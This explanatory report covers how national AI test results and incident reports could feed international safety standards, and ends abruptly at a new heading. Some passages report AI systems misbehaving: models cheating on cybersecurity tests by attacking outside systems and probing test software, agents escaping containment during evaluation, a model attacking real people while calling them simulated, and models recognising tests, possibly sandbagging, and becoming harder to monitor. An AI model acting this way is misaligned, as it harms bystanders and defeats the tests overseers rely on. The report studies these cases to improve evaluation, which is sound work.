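# How national AI testing and reporting data can inform international AI safety standards

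## What national test data, incident reports and international standards are

International AI safety standards are documents in which bodies open to many countries set out common definitions, methods or requirements for making AI systems safe. Individual governments collect national testing and reporting data, which consist of results from tests of advanced AI models and reports of cases where an AI system did harm or nearly did. Standards writers need evidence of what AI systems actually do, and governments now hold some of it. But each government gathers its data under its own law, in its own language and with its own test set-up, while an international standard has to work in many countries. Much of the work of using the data to write a standard is dealing with these differences.

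### Test results and who holds them

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or system can do, tends to do or refuses to do. A tester might give a model fifty hacking exercises and count how many it completes, or ask it for help with a chemical weapon in many wordings and count the refusals. The result is a number together with the conditions that produced it, including the model version, the tools it could use, the number of attempts and the grading method. It also matters whether the tester examined a model (the trained network alone) or a system (the model plus instructions, filters and connections to other software), because the same model can behave quite differently in two systems.

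Within government, public national institutes do most of this testing of advanced AI. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the country's measurement agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Developers probably hold far more test data than any institute because they test their own models before release. Independent evaluators also hold some.

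Not all of this is shared. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. It still issues guidance, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a CAISSI draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability AI gives a person attempting a task. Such guidance is less useful to people drafting standards when the results are unpublished, because it is hard to judge a test method without seeing what it produced.

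### Incident reports and who holds them

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, though laws and frameworks define the term differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents to include events that caused or could have caused harm to people, property or the environment. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not.

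Developers will often be the first to learn of an incident. Regulators learn of it if the law requires the developer to tell them, or if they ask. In November 2026, the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Public databases gather further cases, largely from the press and volunteers. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) criticises these databases for lacking detail and a common structure. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, proposes a single framework that combines mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting.

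An institute knows how many times it ran a test, but nobody knows how many uses of AI a set of incident reports is drawn from, or how many incidents went unreported.

In 2026, test data and incident reports also began to overlap. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped containment during an evaluation in July and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its own systems had reached outside systems during tests after a configuration error. Both events were incidents that happened during tests, and a country that files test data and incident reports in separate offices may well miss the connection.

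### The kinds of standard

NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) uses the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition of a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. People also use the word more loosely, for almost any official advice. Under the ISO definition, NIST's own AI Risk Management Framework, which companies and standards writers cite widely, is a guideline and not a standard. Standards themselves can contain guidelines or requirements. The NTIA, a US agency for telecommunications policy, explains that requirements contain "shall" and "shall not".

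*Standards at a glance*, from the AI Standards Hub, a British information service, sorts standards into five kinds by purpose. The examples below all come from the joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The last column suggests where national data could be used.

| Kind | What it sets | AI example | National data that could inform it |
|---|---|---|---|
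| Terminology | Shared terms and definitions | ISO/IEC 22989, on AI concepts and terms | Incidents that fit no existing category |
| Process and management | How an organisation runs its work | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation | Reports showing where a developer's controls failed |
| Measurement | Metrics and points of reference | ISO/IEC 4213, on performance metrics for tasks such as classification | Repeated runs showing how much a metric varies |
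| Product testing and performance | Repeatable tests, and levels a product must reach | ISO/IEC 42119 series, on testing AI, including red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) | Several institutes' results on one test |
| Interface | What lets separate systems work together | ISO/IEC 25870, a draft list of fields for incident reports | Reports that two countries' databases cannot match up |

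These categories overlap. The draft on incident reports defines terms as well as fields, so it could go in the first row. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) combines measurement with product testing because the two overlap so much in work on advanced AI.

Terminology causes real trouble because official definitions of AI differ. NIST lists four current definitions side by side. The ISO/IEC text and the US statute both refer to "human-defined objectives", while the 2024 definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, refers to "explicit or implicit objectives". A system that pursues a goal nobody gave it fits the OECD wording more easily than the other two, and a safety standard might need to cover such behaviour.

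### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The European Union also has harmonised standards, which are voluntary but have legal effect. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard in support of a particular law, then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a company that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume it meets the corresponding part of the law unless someone shows otherwise. A company may comply in another way, but it must then demonstrate that it meets the law.

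The Commission announced the first harmonised standard under the EU's AI Act, EN 18286:2026, on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard covers quality management and gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, which applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light* gives the start dates for the duties as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside products that EU safety law already covers. EN 18286 concerns a company's processes and management, so test scores have little direct bearing on it.

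### The bodies that write standards

ISO and the IEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, one per country, each with an equal vote. Their joint AI committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, is usually called SC 42. It was created in 2017, and the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat, according to ISO. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) counted 48 participating members. China is one of the active members, and a Chinese expert led the working group on computational methods, according to a list published by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* calls SC 42 the most active and established body in the field, but criticises it for working slowly, usually revising a standard only every five years, and selling most of its texts.

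A national institute has no seat on SC 42. It has to work through its country's standards body, which typically runs a "mirror committee" of local experts to settle the national position. India's mirror committee, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards, is the bureau's LITD 30. NIST describes US government agencies as one set of stakeholders among many. An institute can therefore use good data to argue its case within its own delegation, but it can't vote on SC 42 itself.

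JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes the harmonised standards for the AI Act. It cooperates with SC 42 under the Vienna Agreement. Outsiders have found JTC 21's work hard to follow. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

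The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency with 194 member states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* expressed reservations about it in 2024, citing complaints of weak procedures and politically motivated proposals. Biometric Update reports that the ITU's security study group has since gone from eight work items on AI agents to 25 within a year, and that 54 governments backed a new group on agent identity in July 2026. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association whose membership is heavily American, also writes AI standards. The OECD does not write technical standards of this kind, but they often draw on its definitions and frameworks.

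### The national institutes and their Network

The institutes have their own network, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government announced in December 2025 that it had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that the Network completed its first guidance on testing around the time it met in Seoul that year.

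The Network has the testing expertise, and SC 42 has the wider membership. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes*, a policy brief written before the Network existed, rated a small group of like-minded countries high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy. It rated a committee as broad as SC 42 low on speed and expertise but high on legitimacy. These ratings were judgements rather than measurements, but the membership lists support the point about legitimacy, since China, which builds some of the most capable models, belongs to SC 42 and not to the Network.

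The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and CAISI became CAISSI in the autumn of 2026. The second change followed an executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, keeps the existing statutory definition for now and calls for a proposed new one within 60 days. So "SI" in an American document of late 2026 means what other countries call AI, not a more advanced class of system, though that could change. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* warns of consequences if federal terms begin to diverge from those in international standards.

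### The path from data to standard

In outline, the work runs through eight steps:

1. Collect. Institutes run tests, and regulators and databases take in incident reports.
2. Compare. Institutes in different countries test the same model and see whether their results agree.
3. Combine. Analysts fit incident reports from several countries into one set of categories and pool them.
4. Share. Governments decide which sensitive results to pass to one another, and under what protection.
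5. Draft. Experts turn the findings into text: a definition, a test method, a limit.
6. Negotiate. National delegations comment on the draft, amend it and vote.
7. Adopt. Legislators, regulators and buyers take the standard up.
8. Check compliance. Laboratories and auditors carry out conformity assessment, which means checking that a product or organisation meets the standard. Under a mutual recognition agreement, one country accepts results or certificates from another.

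Real cases do not always follow this order. The draft standard on incident reports, ISO/IEC 25870, is the closest thing to a current example, and it started at step five. *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, by its editor Garris, describes how the OECD presented a reporting framework with 29 data elements to SC 42 in spring 2025 and asked the committee to turn it into a standard. The working draft has 36 elements, and the target date for publication is October 2027. The draft was not based on a large pool of national reports, because none exists yet, and the standard is meant to make one possible. *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence*, the project notice from the British standards body BSI, explains that regulations are starting to require incident reports and that the data will be inconsistent without a common framework.

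Some steps are also more ready than others. NIST ranks terminology and testing methods as urgent and ready for standardisation, but conformity assessment and the datasets that testers use as needing more scientific work first. A country could in principle have an agreed way to test models long before it has an agreed way to certify them.

### One country's data, many countries' standard

National data and an international standard first diverge in which events they count. The draft ISO/IEC definition of an incident covers an event that "results or can result in harm", including near misses. The voluntary practices that three US agencies issued in October 2026 address AI agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine an operator's rules or safeguards, according to ExecutiveGov's summary. If a chatbot does just what its operator intended and gives a patient a dangerous dose, that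 is an incident under the ISO/IEC draft but falls outside the US practices. The draft will not settle such differences. According to Garris, it does not specify who must report, to whom, or when an incident is serious enough to report. Those questions stay with national law.

Test results can also be hard to compare. Two institutes can test the same model honestly and get different scores because one allowed more attempts, gave the model better tools, or graded more strictly. A model that refuses dangerous requests in English may not refuse them in Swahili or Korean, so testing in one language is not enough to show how it behaves in others.

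CAISI's mission includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. This gives delegations from other countries a reason to check its measurements, though it doesn't make them wrong. According to Biometric Update's account of recent UN proposals, it is still an open question whether one country would recognise an evaluation done in another. In one of those proposals, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called in September 2026 for a UN convention on AI safeguards and named distrust between countries as the obstacle. He would begin with scientific cooperation on comparable testing methods and on reporting incidents across borders.

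## Producing test results that other countries can use

Another country can use a test result if its experts can see what the test measured and could, at least in principle, run it again. The ten members of the Network have agreed on much of what this requires. In February 2026, after a meeting in San Diego the previous December, they published eight areas of consensus, which appear in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*:

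- Evaluators should state what they are testing for before they build or run anything.
- They should explain their methods and choices well enough for others to repeat the work.
- They should decide whether to estimate a model's best performance or its performance in expected use, and set up the test to match.
- They should check quality, for example by reading transcripts, even when money is short.
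- They should report each evaluation separately, including the elicitation (the adjusting of prompts, tools and settings to show what a model is able to do).
- Non-specialists should be able to understand the headline findings.
- Results should come with estimates of uncertainty and should hold outside the test.
- Evaluators should consider different languages and cultures.

Few evaluators would dispute any of this. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus "preliminary", and the Network left five harder questions open. Should an evaluation start from a risk model, meaning a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm? What should an evaluator with little money do first? How much of a method is it safe to publish? How flexible should a report template be? How should evaluators test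 whole systems rather than models? AISI reports that by July 2026 members had published papers on three of these questions: France on priorities, Canada on what to publish and Singapore on systems. None of the papers is mainly about risk models or report templates.

The Network finished its first detailed guidance that same month. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is written for third-party evaluators and covers tests graded by software or another AI model. The steps below follow its order, from the purpose of a test to fixing bugs, and use an invented case. An institute has to advise its government on whether a new model is so good at finding security flaws in software that defenders should get it a few weeks before the public does.

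### From the decision to the benchmark

A testing institute first writes down the decision that the test will inform. According to AISI, the French institute recommends asking what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. A broad purpose such as "measure cyber ability" might make the results useful to several government offices, but nobody can then say in advance which score would matter, and a reader abroad may apply the score to a decision it can't support.

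Next, the institute defines what it is measuring, which evaluators call the construct. "Finds security flaws" is too loose, but a second institute could test "identifies a flaw in an unfamiliar program of up to 1,000 lines, with no hint about where to look". A narrow definition limits what the institute can claim afterwards. Finding a flaw and writing an attack that exploits it are different skills, and the Network advises evaluators to measure such components separately. If the institute combines both into one "cyber score", a foreign agency concerned only with attacks can't use it.

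Then the institute looks for a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. A public benchmark is cheap, and other people's results on it provide a check, but models may have trained on the questions. Multiple-choice questions about computer security are easy to grade, but they mostly test knowledge. Asking the model to read real code comes closer to the construct but is harder to grade. The Network warns that automating grading can push evaluators towards tasks a machine can score. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users claim it measures. An institute that can't explain how a benchmark relates to its construct should reject the benchmark, even if that means having no quick number to report.

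### Why scoring stays fixed when prompts need not

The protocol is the full set of procedures for the test, from choosing the questions to grading the answers. According to the Network, evaluators should always keep the scoring the same when they compare results, but whether they also keep the prompts and settings the same depends on what they want to learn.

In a hypothetical example, two models attempt the same 100 tasks. A strict grading rule counts an answer only if it names the flaw in the code and the line where it occurs, while a lenient rule requires only the flaw.

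| Prompt | Grading rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt for both | Strict | 40 | 25 |
| Best prompt found for each | Strict | 44 | 52 |
| Best prompt found for each | Lenient | 60 | 66 |

Model A does better than model B when both get the same prompt, perhaps because B misreads the format, but B does better when each model gets its best prompt. Both comparisons are sound. The first is useful to a buyer who plans to use the shared prompt whichever model they choose. A government worried about attackers needs the second, because attackers will try more than one prompt.

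Suppose one country tests model A and grades leniently, while another tests model B and grades strictly. They publish scores of 60 for A and 52 for B. A appears to be eight points ahead, although B beats A under either grading rule. The scores aren't comparable because the two rules count different answers as successes. If the second country kept B's answers, the first can regrade them under its own rule. An evaluator may also change the prompt to find out how it affects what the model does. Regrading can't correct for that difference, because the old answers don't show how B would have responded to a different prompt.

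Scoring also includes the rule for combining repeated attempts. A model that solves a task on one attempt in five will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10). One institute could therefore report 20% and another 89% for the same behaviour.

Evaluators often use an AI model, called a judge model, to grade another model's open-ended answers. The Network advises evaluators to check the judge model's grades against human grades on a representative sample. To keep scoring constant, two institutes would need to use the same version of the same judge model with the same written criteria, which they can't always arrange. OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning text of OpenAI's models, and AISI said the restriction made its evaluations less effective and less comparable, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas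 falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

### How hard to try

Evaluators can vary how much work they put into elicitation. Testing a model with default settings takes little work and may resemble ordinary use, but it can miss abilities that a determined user would bring out. Heavy elicitation gets closer to the upper limit of what the model can do, but it takes more work and can fit the prompts so closely to the test questions that the score overstates the model's ability on other tasks. In the invented case, the institute wants an estimate near that limit, while a hospital choosing a chatbot would care more about typical performance.

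The Network recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets to guard against overfitting. The evaluator explores with a few questions (for example, two to five), tunes prompts and settings on 70–80% of the total, and uses the remaining 20–30% once, for the final score. The Network calls tuning and reporting on the same questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

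However, the split makes the final score less precise. If a benchmark has 200 questions and about 50 remain for the final score, a result of 40% has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 26% to 54%. With all 200 questions, the interval would be about 33% to 47%. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. For a small benchmark, tuning on fewer questions seems sensible.

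The hardest finding for other countries to use is that a model could not do a task, with no account of how hard the testers tried. The testers might have stopped after one prompt, or left on the safeguards that make the model refuse. If a second institute then gets a higher score, it can't tell whether it found a real difference or just made more effort.

### Running, debugging and reporting

The Network recommends small trial runs before the full test, and shared software such as Inspect or Moonshot instead of custom code. Shared software reduces one-off errors and makes it easier for others to repeat a test. But a bug in that software could affect every country's results in the same way, so comparing the results would not reveal it. Occasionally running the test on independent code would help catch such bugs.

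The company that hosts a model can also affect its score. Two hosts may offer nominally the same model with different limits on text length, or one may offer a compressed version that performs worse. The Network therefore advises evaluators to run a few questions, compare the results with the developer's published scores, and investigate large differences. This is a good way to catch a faulty set-up, but if an institute looks for bugs only when its score is below the developer's, the errors that remain will tend to inflate the model's score.

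Test scores can also overstate a model's ability if they include runs in which it cheated. AISI ran five models from OpenAI and Anthropic through cybersecurity tasks, 475 runs each, and found attempts to cheat in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Without being prompted to cheat, the models searched for solutions online, attacked systems outside the task and probed the test software for answers. AISI does not take the word "cheating" to imply an intent to deceive. Asking the models about their behaviour was unreliable, because they described it as wrong in fewer than half of cases. An automated monitor searched for the attempts and may have missed some, so AISI treats the figures as lower bounds. If an institute publishes only an average score and deletes the transcripts, other countries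 cannot check whether cheating affected the result.

A single combined figure is easy to quote but does not show which test produced which result, so the Network's members agreed on separate reporting. They did not agree on how strict the reporting template should be. A fixed template makes reports from different countries easier to compare, while a flexible one suits a wider range of tests.

The report should also state whether a margin of error applies to a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark or to its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST drew this distinction in AI 800-3 in February 2026, according to ExecutiveGov. Accuracy on the wider population is less certain, and it is usually what a standards committee cares about. NIST demonstrated statistical methods for estimating this uncertainty using data from 22 models on three benchmarks.

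### The minimum record

For another institute to repeat the test, it needs at least the following. Most of the items come from the Network's guidance.

- The purpose of the test and the definition of what it measures.
- The exact model version, the dates of the test, the company that hosted the model, and any known details of how it did so.
- The benchmark version, the questions used, and how the evaluator divided them between tuning and final scoring.
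- The full prompts, and any tools the model could use.
- The settings, including those that control randomness and how much reasoning the model does before it answers.
- Whether safeguards were on or off, and any attempts to get around them.
- The number of attempts per question and the rule for combining them.
- The grading criteria, plus the judge model, its version, its prompt and how often it agreed with human graders.
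- The version of the test code.
- Complete logs of the model's answers and of the judge's grading.
- The settings the evaluator tried and dropped, with reasons.
- The final results with their uncertainty, and a note of refusals, cheating and any signs that the model recognised the test.

Even with a detailed record of the first test, a second run won't match exactly. Models can give different answers to the same prompt even at the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because of how hosting companies batch requests. Institutes should therefore expect repeat results to fall within a stated range. Some of the record, such as questions about chemical weapons, may be too dangerous to publish and would have to go to other governments privately.

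### What the guidance leaves out

The Network's guidance covers a fairly small part of AI testing. The Australian government's summary, in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), lists what is outside its scope:

- tests of AI agents
- red-team tests of a model's safeguards
- propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
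- human uplift studies
- expert assessments of whether a model can do specialised work at a professional level
- open-world evaluations, an emerging method
- the building of new tests
- the interpretation of results

These gaps matter for safety standards because many worries about advanced AI concern agents, weak safeguards and help for would-be attackers. Much of the advice still applies to agents, and AISI says the Network will give them particular attention next. CAISSI's draft on uplift may help fill another gap. According to Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), the results of system tests depend heavily on context and are difficult to compare across deployments.

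The Network's guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a US document about automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026, with comments due by 31 March, and the Network was still citing that draft in July. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's guidance has sections that correspond to the first two parts but none for the third, so its ten members currently have more detailed shared advice on producing results than on interpreting them. Both documents concentrate on capability. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on the draft from Princeton, argues that accuracy alone is not enough and that NIST should make reliability a separate objective. A model could average 80% by always solving the same 80 tasks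 out of 100, or by solving every task four times in five.

Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Network's guidance notes that the Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is true of the test itself and doesn't come from a bug or a poor method. External validity means the result also holds in real-world conditions. Reproducibility means others can get the same result with the same materials and method. The Network's steps particularly help with internal validity and reproducibility. External validity is harder to secure by procedure, and an evaluator could follow the guidance closely and still get results that don't hold in real-world conditions.

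### Benchmarks that are too easy or have leaked

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so highly that it no longer separates them. This is easy to see in the scores. If three models get 97, 98 and 98 out of 100, the differences may be due to chance or to faulty questions.

Contamination is harder to detect. It happens when a model has trained on the questions or their format, and so scores higher than it would on new material. One defence is to keep the questions private. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes how Scale AI did this with DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with the American centre. The best of roughly 30 models scored about 67%, so the benchmark is still hard enough to show differences between models.

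However, keeping test questions secret makes a result harder for other countries to check, because they can't inspect the questions for mistakes or judge whether they suit their own language and laws. As a compromise, one trusted body could hold the questions and run everyone's models on them. NIST began something like this in July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Model providers submit their models, and NIST tests them on hidden data with common metrics. The scores are comparable, but participants have to trust that NIST's questions are sound. Governments could reduce that dependence by each contributing some questions, or by letting a few foreign experts inspect them.

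### Models that recognise a test

Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves differently as a result, the test results don't generalise to its behaviour outside the test.

AISI tests some models before their release, and since May 2026 it has used this work to track how easily monitors can catch AI agents that misbehave. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make this possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the same work for a wider audience. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*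 (2026). This figure does not show how often the model changed its behaviour, which would be more useful to know but is much harder to measure.

An OpenAI study from November 2026 tried to measure how models' behaviour differs between tests and real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' results on a test of respecting warnings with their behaviour in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, although one might expect them to behave better when they recognised a test.

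The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain part of this. They respected the warning in 61.3% of the runs where they guessed correctly, but in only 22.8% of the runs where they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning itself for a trick. The sample was small, with six models from one company, and the test cases only approximately matched the real ones. Still, the study is evidence against assuming that models always perform better when they recognize a test.

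A model's written reasoning is also an incomplete guide to whether it has recognised a test. The Network asks evaluators to report any recognition the model states, but cautions that a model may recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic has looked for signs of recognition inside its models. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, these internal readings linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gave little indication of which way awareness shifted those choices or by how much. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises this gap. Readers can't correct the test results for awareness without knowing the direction of its effect.

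Models that scored better on the OpenAI test also tended to do better in real use, so OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* concludes that the test still had some value for comparing models. Such comparisons therefore look more reliable than the measured rates of bad behaviour. A standard that requires a developer to show improvement over its previous model would have better evidence behind it than one that sets a maximum rate, at least where the rate comes from a test that models can recognise.

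Bad behaviour in a test also remains evidence. AISI investigated a cybersecurity evaluation in which Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Together with OpenAI's results, this suggests that bad behaviour in a test shows what a model may do, but not how often it will do it elsewhere.

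A clean test result is weaker evidence of safety when the model may have recognised the test. According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that a model could "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, on a test of dangerous abilities. The problem therefore affects capability tests too. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

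Most testers respond by making tests more realistic and by adding other evidence. OpenAI combines test scores with monitoring of real use and with AI agents that search for failures, and warns that a test realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, explains that the EU Code requires developers to use elicitation methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging, and to leave a safety margin for the limits of their assessments when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Neither the Code's general rule nor the Network's guidance specifies how large that margin should be when, in 96% of runs, a model considers whether it is being evaluated.

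## Checking whether different countries' tests agree

A full record lets a second institute repeat a test, but only repeating it shows whether the two get the same result. In an interlaboratory comparison, several laboratories measure the same thing, each with its own staff and equipment, and the spread of their results shows how far to trust a single one. If three institutes test one model and report 61%, 62% and 64%, a standards committee can use any of the three results, but if they report 45%, 62% and 78%, the result depends heavily on who ran the test, which no institute could learn from its own result alone.

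### How measurement institutes do it

Metrology, the science of measurement, has relied on such comparisons for decades. In 1999, national measurement institutes signed an arrangement under the International Committee for Weights and Measures to recognise one another's measurement standards and calibration certificates. To support this, institutes take part in "key comparisons", in which they measure the same object in turn or measure samples from the same batch. A public database shows how far each institute's result was from a reference value, and how uncertain that difference is.

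Ordinary laboratories take part in proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends many laboratories the same material, such as water containing a known amount of lead, and scores their results.

One common score is the normalised error:

En = (x1 − x2) / √(U1² + U2²)

Here x1 and x2 are the two results, and U1 and U2 are their expanded uncertainties. An expanded uncertainty is usually twice the standard uncertainty, which gives a range that should contain the true value about 95% of the time. If En is between −1 and 1, the results count as agreeing.

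Suppose two institutes each draw 200 items at random from one large pool, test the same model, and report pass rates of 62% and 74%. The standard uncertainty of a proportion p from n items is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 3.4 points for the first institute and 3.1 for the second. Doubling these gives expanded uncertainties of about 6.9 and 6.2 points. The absolute value of En is 12 / √(6.9² + 6.2²), or about 1.3. If both institutes were measuring the same underlying rate, random sampling would produce a difference this large in only about 1 in 100 comparisons. Sampling alone is therefore a poor explanation, and the institutes need to compare their set-ups.

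If two countries' institutes run the same test on the same model and the first reports a score of 62% and the second 74%, the gap alone doesn't show which set-up is at fault. The second institute could sensibly start by regrading the first one's saved answers. If the 62% becomes 71% under the second institute's grading, then grading accounts for nine of the twelve points, and the institutes can look for the other three in the prompts, the software or the sample.

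Results with large uncertainty also pass this check easily. If each institute had used only 50 items, the same results of 62% and 74% would give an En of about 0.65, which counts as agreement. A committee that wants comparable tests should therefore set a maximum for the uncertainty as well as for En.

The example also counts only sampling error, whereas metrologists try to include every source of error they know about. If each institute added eight points of uncertainty for grading mistakes, En would fall to about 0.8.

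AI testing lacks some of metrology's advantages. The organiser of a water test knows how much lead is in the sample, but nobody knows a model's true success rate at hacking. A company may also update a hosted model between one institute's test and the next. Open-weight models largely avoid this problem because anyone can download their trained parameters.

### Three institutes test one model

The Network has published three joint testing exercises. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) links them to San Francisco in November 2024, Paris in February 2025 and Vancouver in July 2025. AISI's account of the Network's work a year later does not mention a fourth. The models tested are now old, so their scores reveal little about current systems. The lasting results are about testing methods, which the exercises were meant to improve. The Australian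 Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the Vancouver exercise as an effort to improve testing, "not ranking models".

The San Francisco exercise was a pilot, and it is the closest of the three to a metrologist's comparison. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the same public benchmarks. GSM8K contains school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model makes something up. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported these scores, in percent:

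| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one, although both institutes had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The three teams shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the difference to the limit on how much the model could write while reasoning and to how the software extracted the final answer. After they fixed both, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points. The model had not changed, so anyone who read only the first result would have mistaken a software problem for a weakness in maths.

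The British and American scores still differ by 1.6 points. Whether that counts as agreement depends on what the ± figures mean, which the Network did not explain. If they are standard uncertainties, En is about 1.0, which is the limit for agreement. If they are expanded uncertainties, En is about 2.0. The ± figures match the standard uncertainty expected for GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, so they are probably standard uncertainties. A report could prevent this confusion by stating which uncertainty it gives.

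On SQuAD2.0, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The American institute asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving detailed instructions, while the other two gave basic instructions. The American score was 9.4 points above the British one, which gives an En of about 9 if the ± figures are again standard uncertainties. This difference measures the effect of elicitation and is much larger than the sampling error each institute reported.

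Teams that debug together because their scores differ may stop looking for mistakes once the scores match, even if a shared mistake remains. In proficiency testing, laboratories normally submit their answers before they see anyone else's. The pilot's participants discussed the similar idea of registering an experiment's design in advance and agreeing how to report negative results.

### How far a judge model can shift a pass rate

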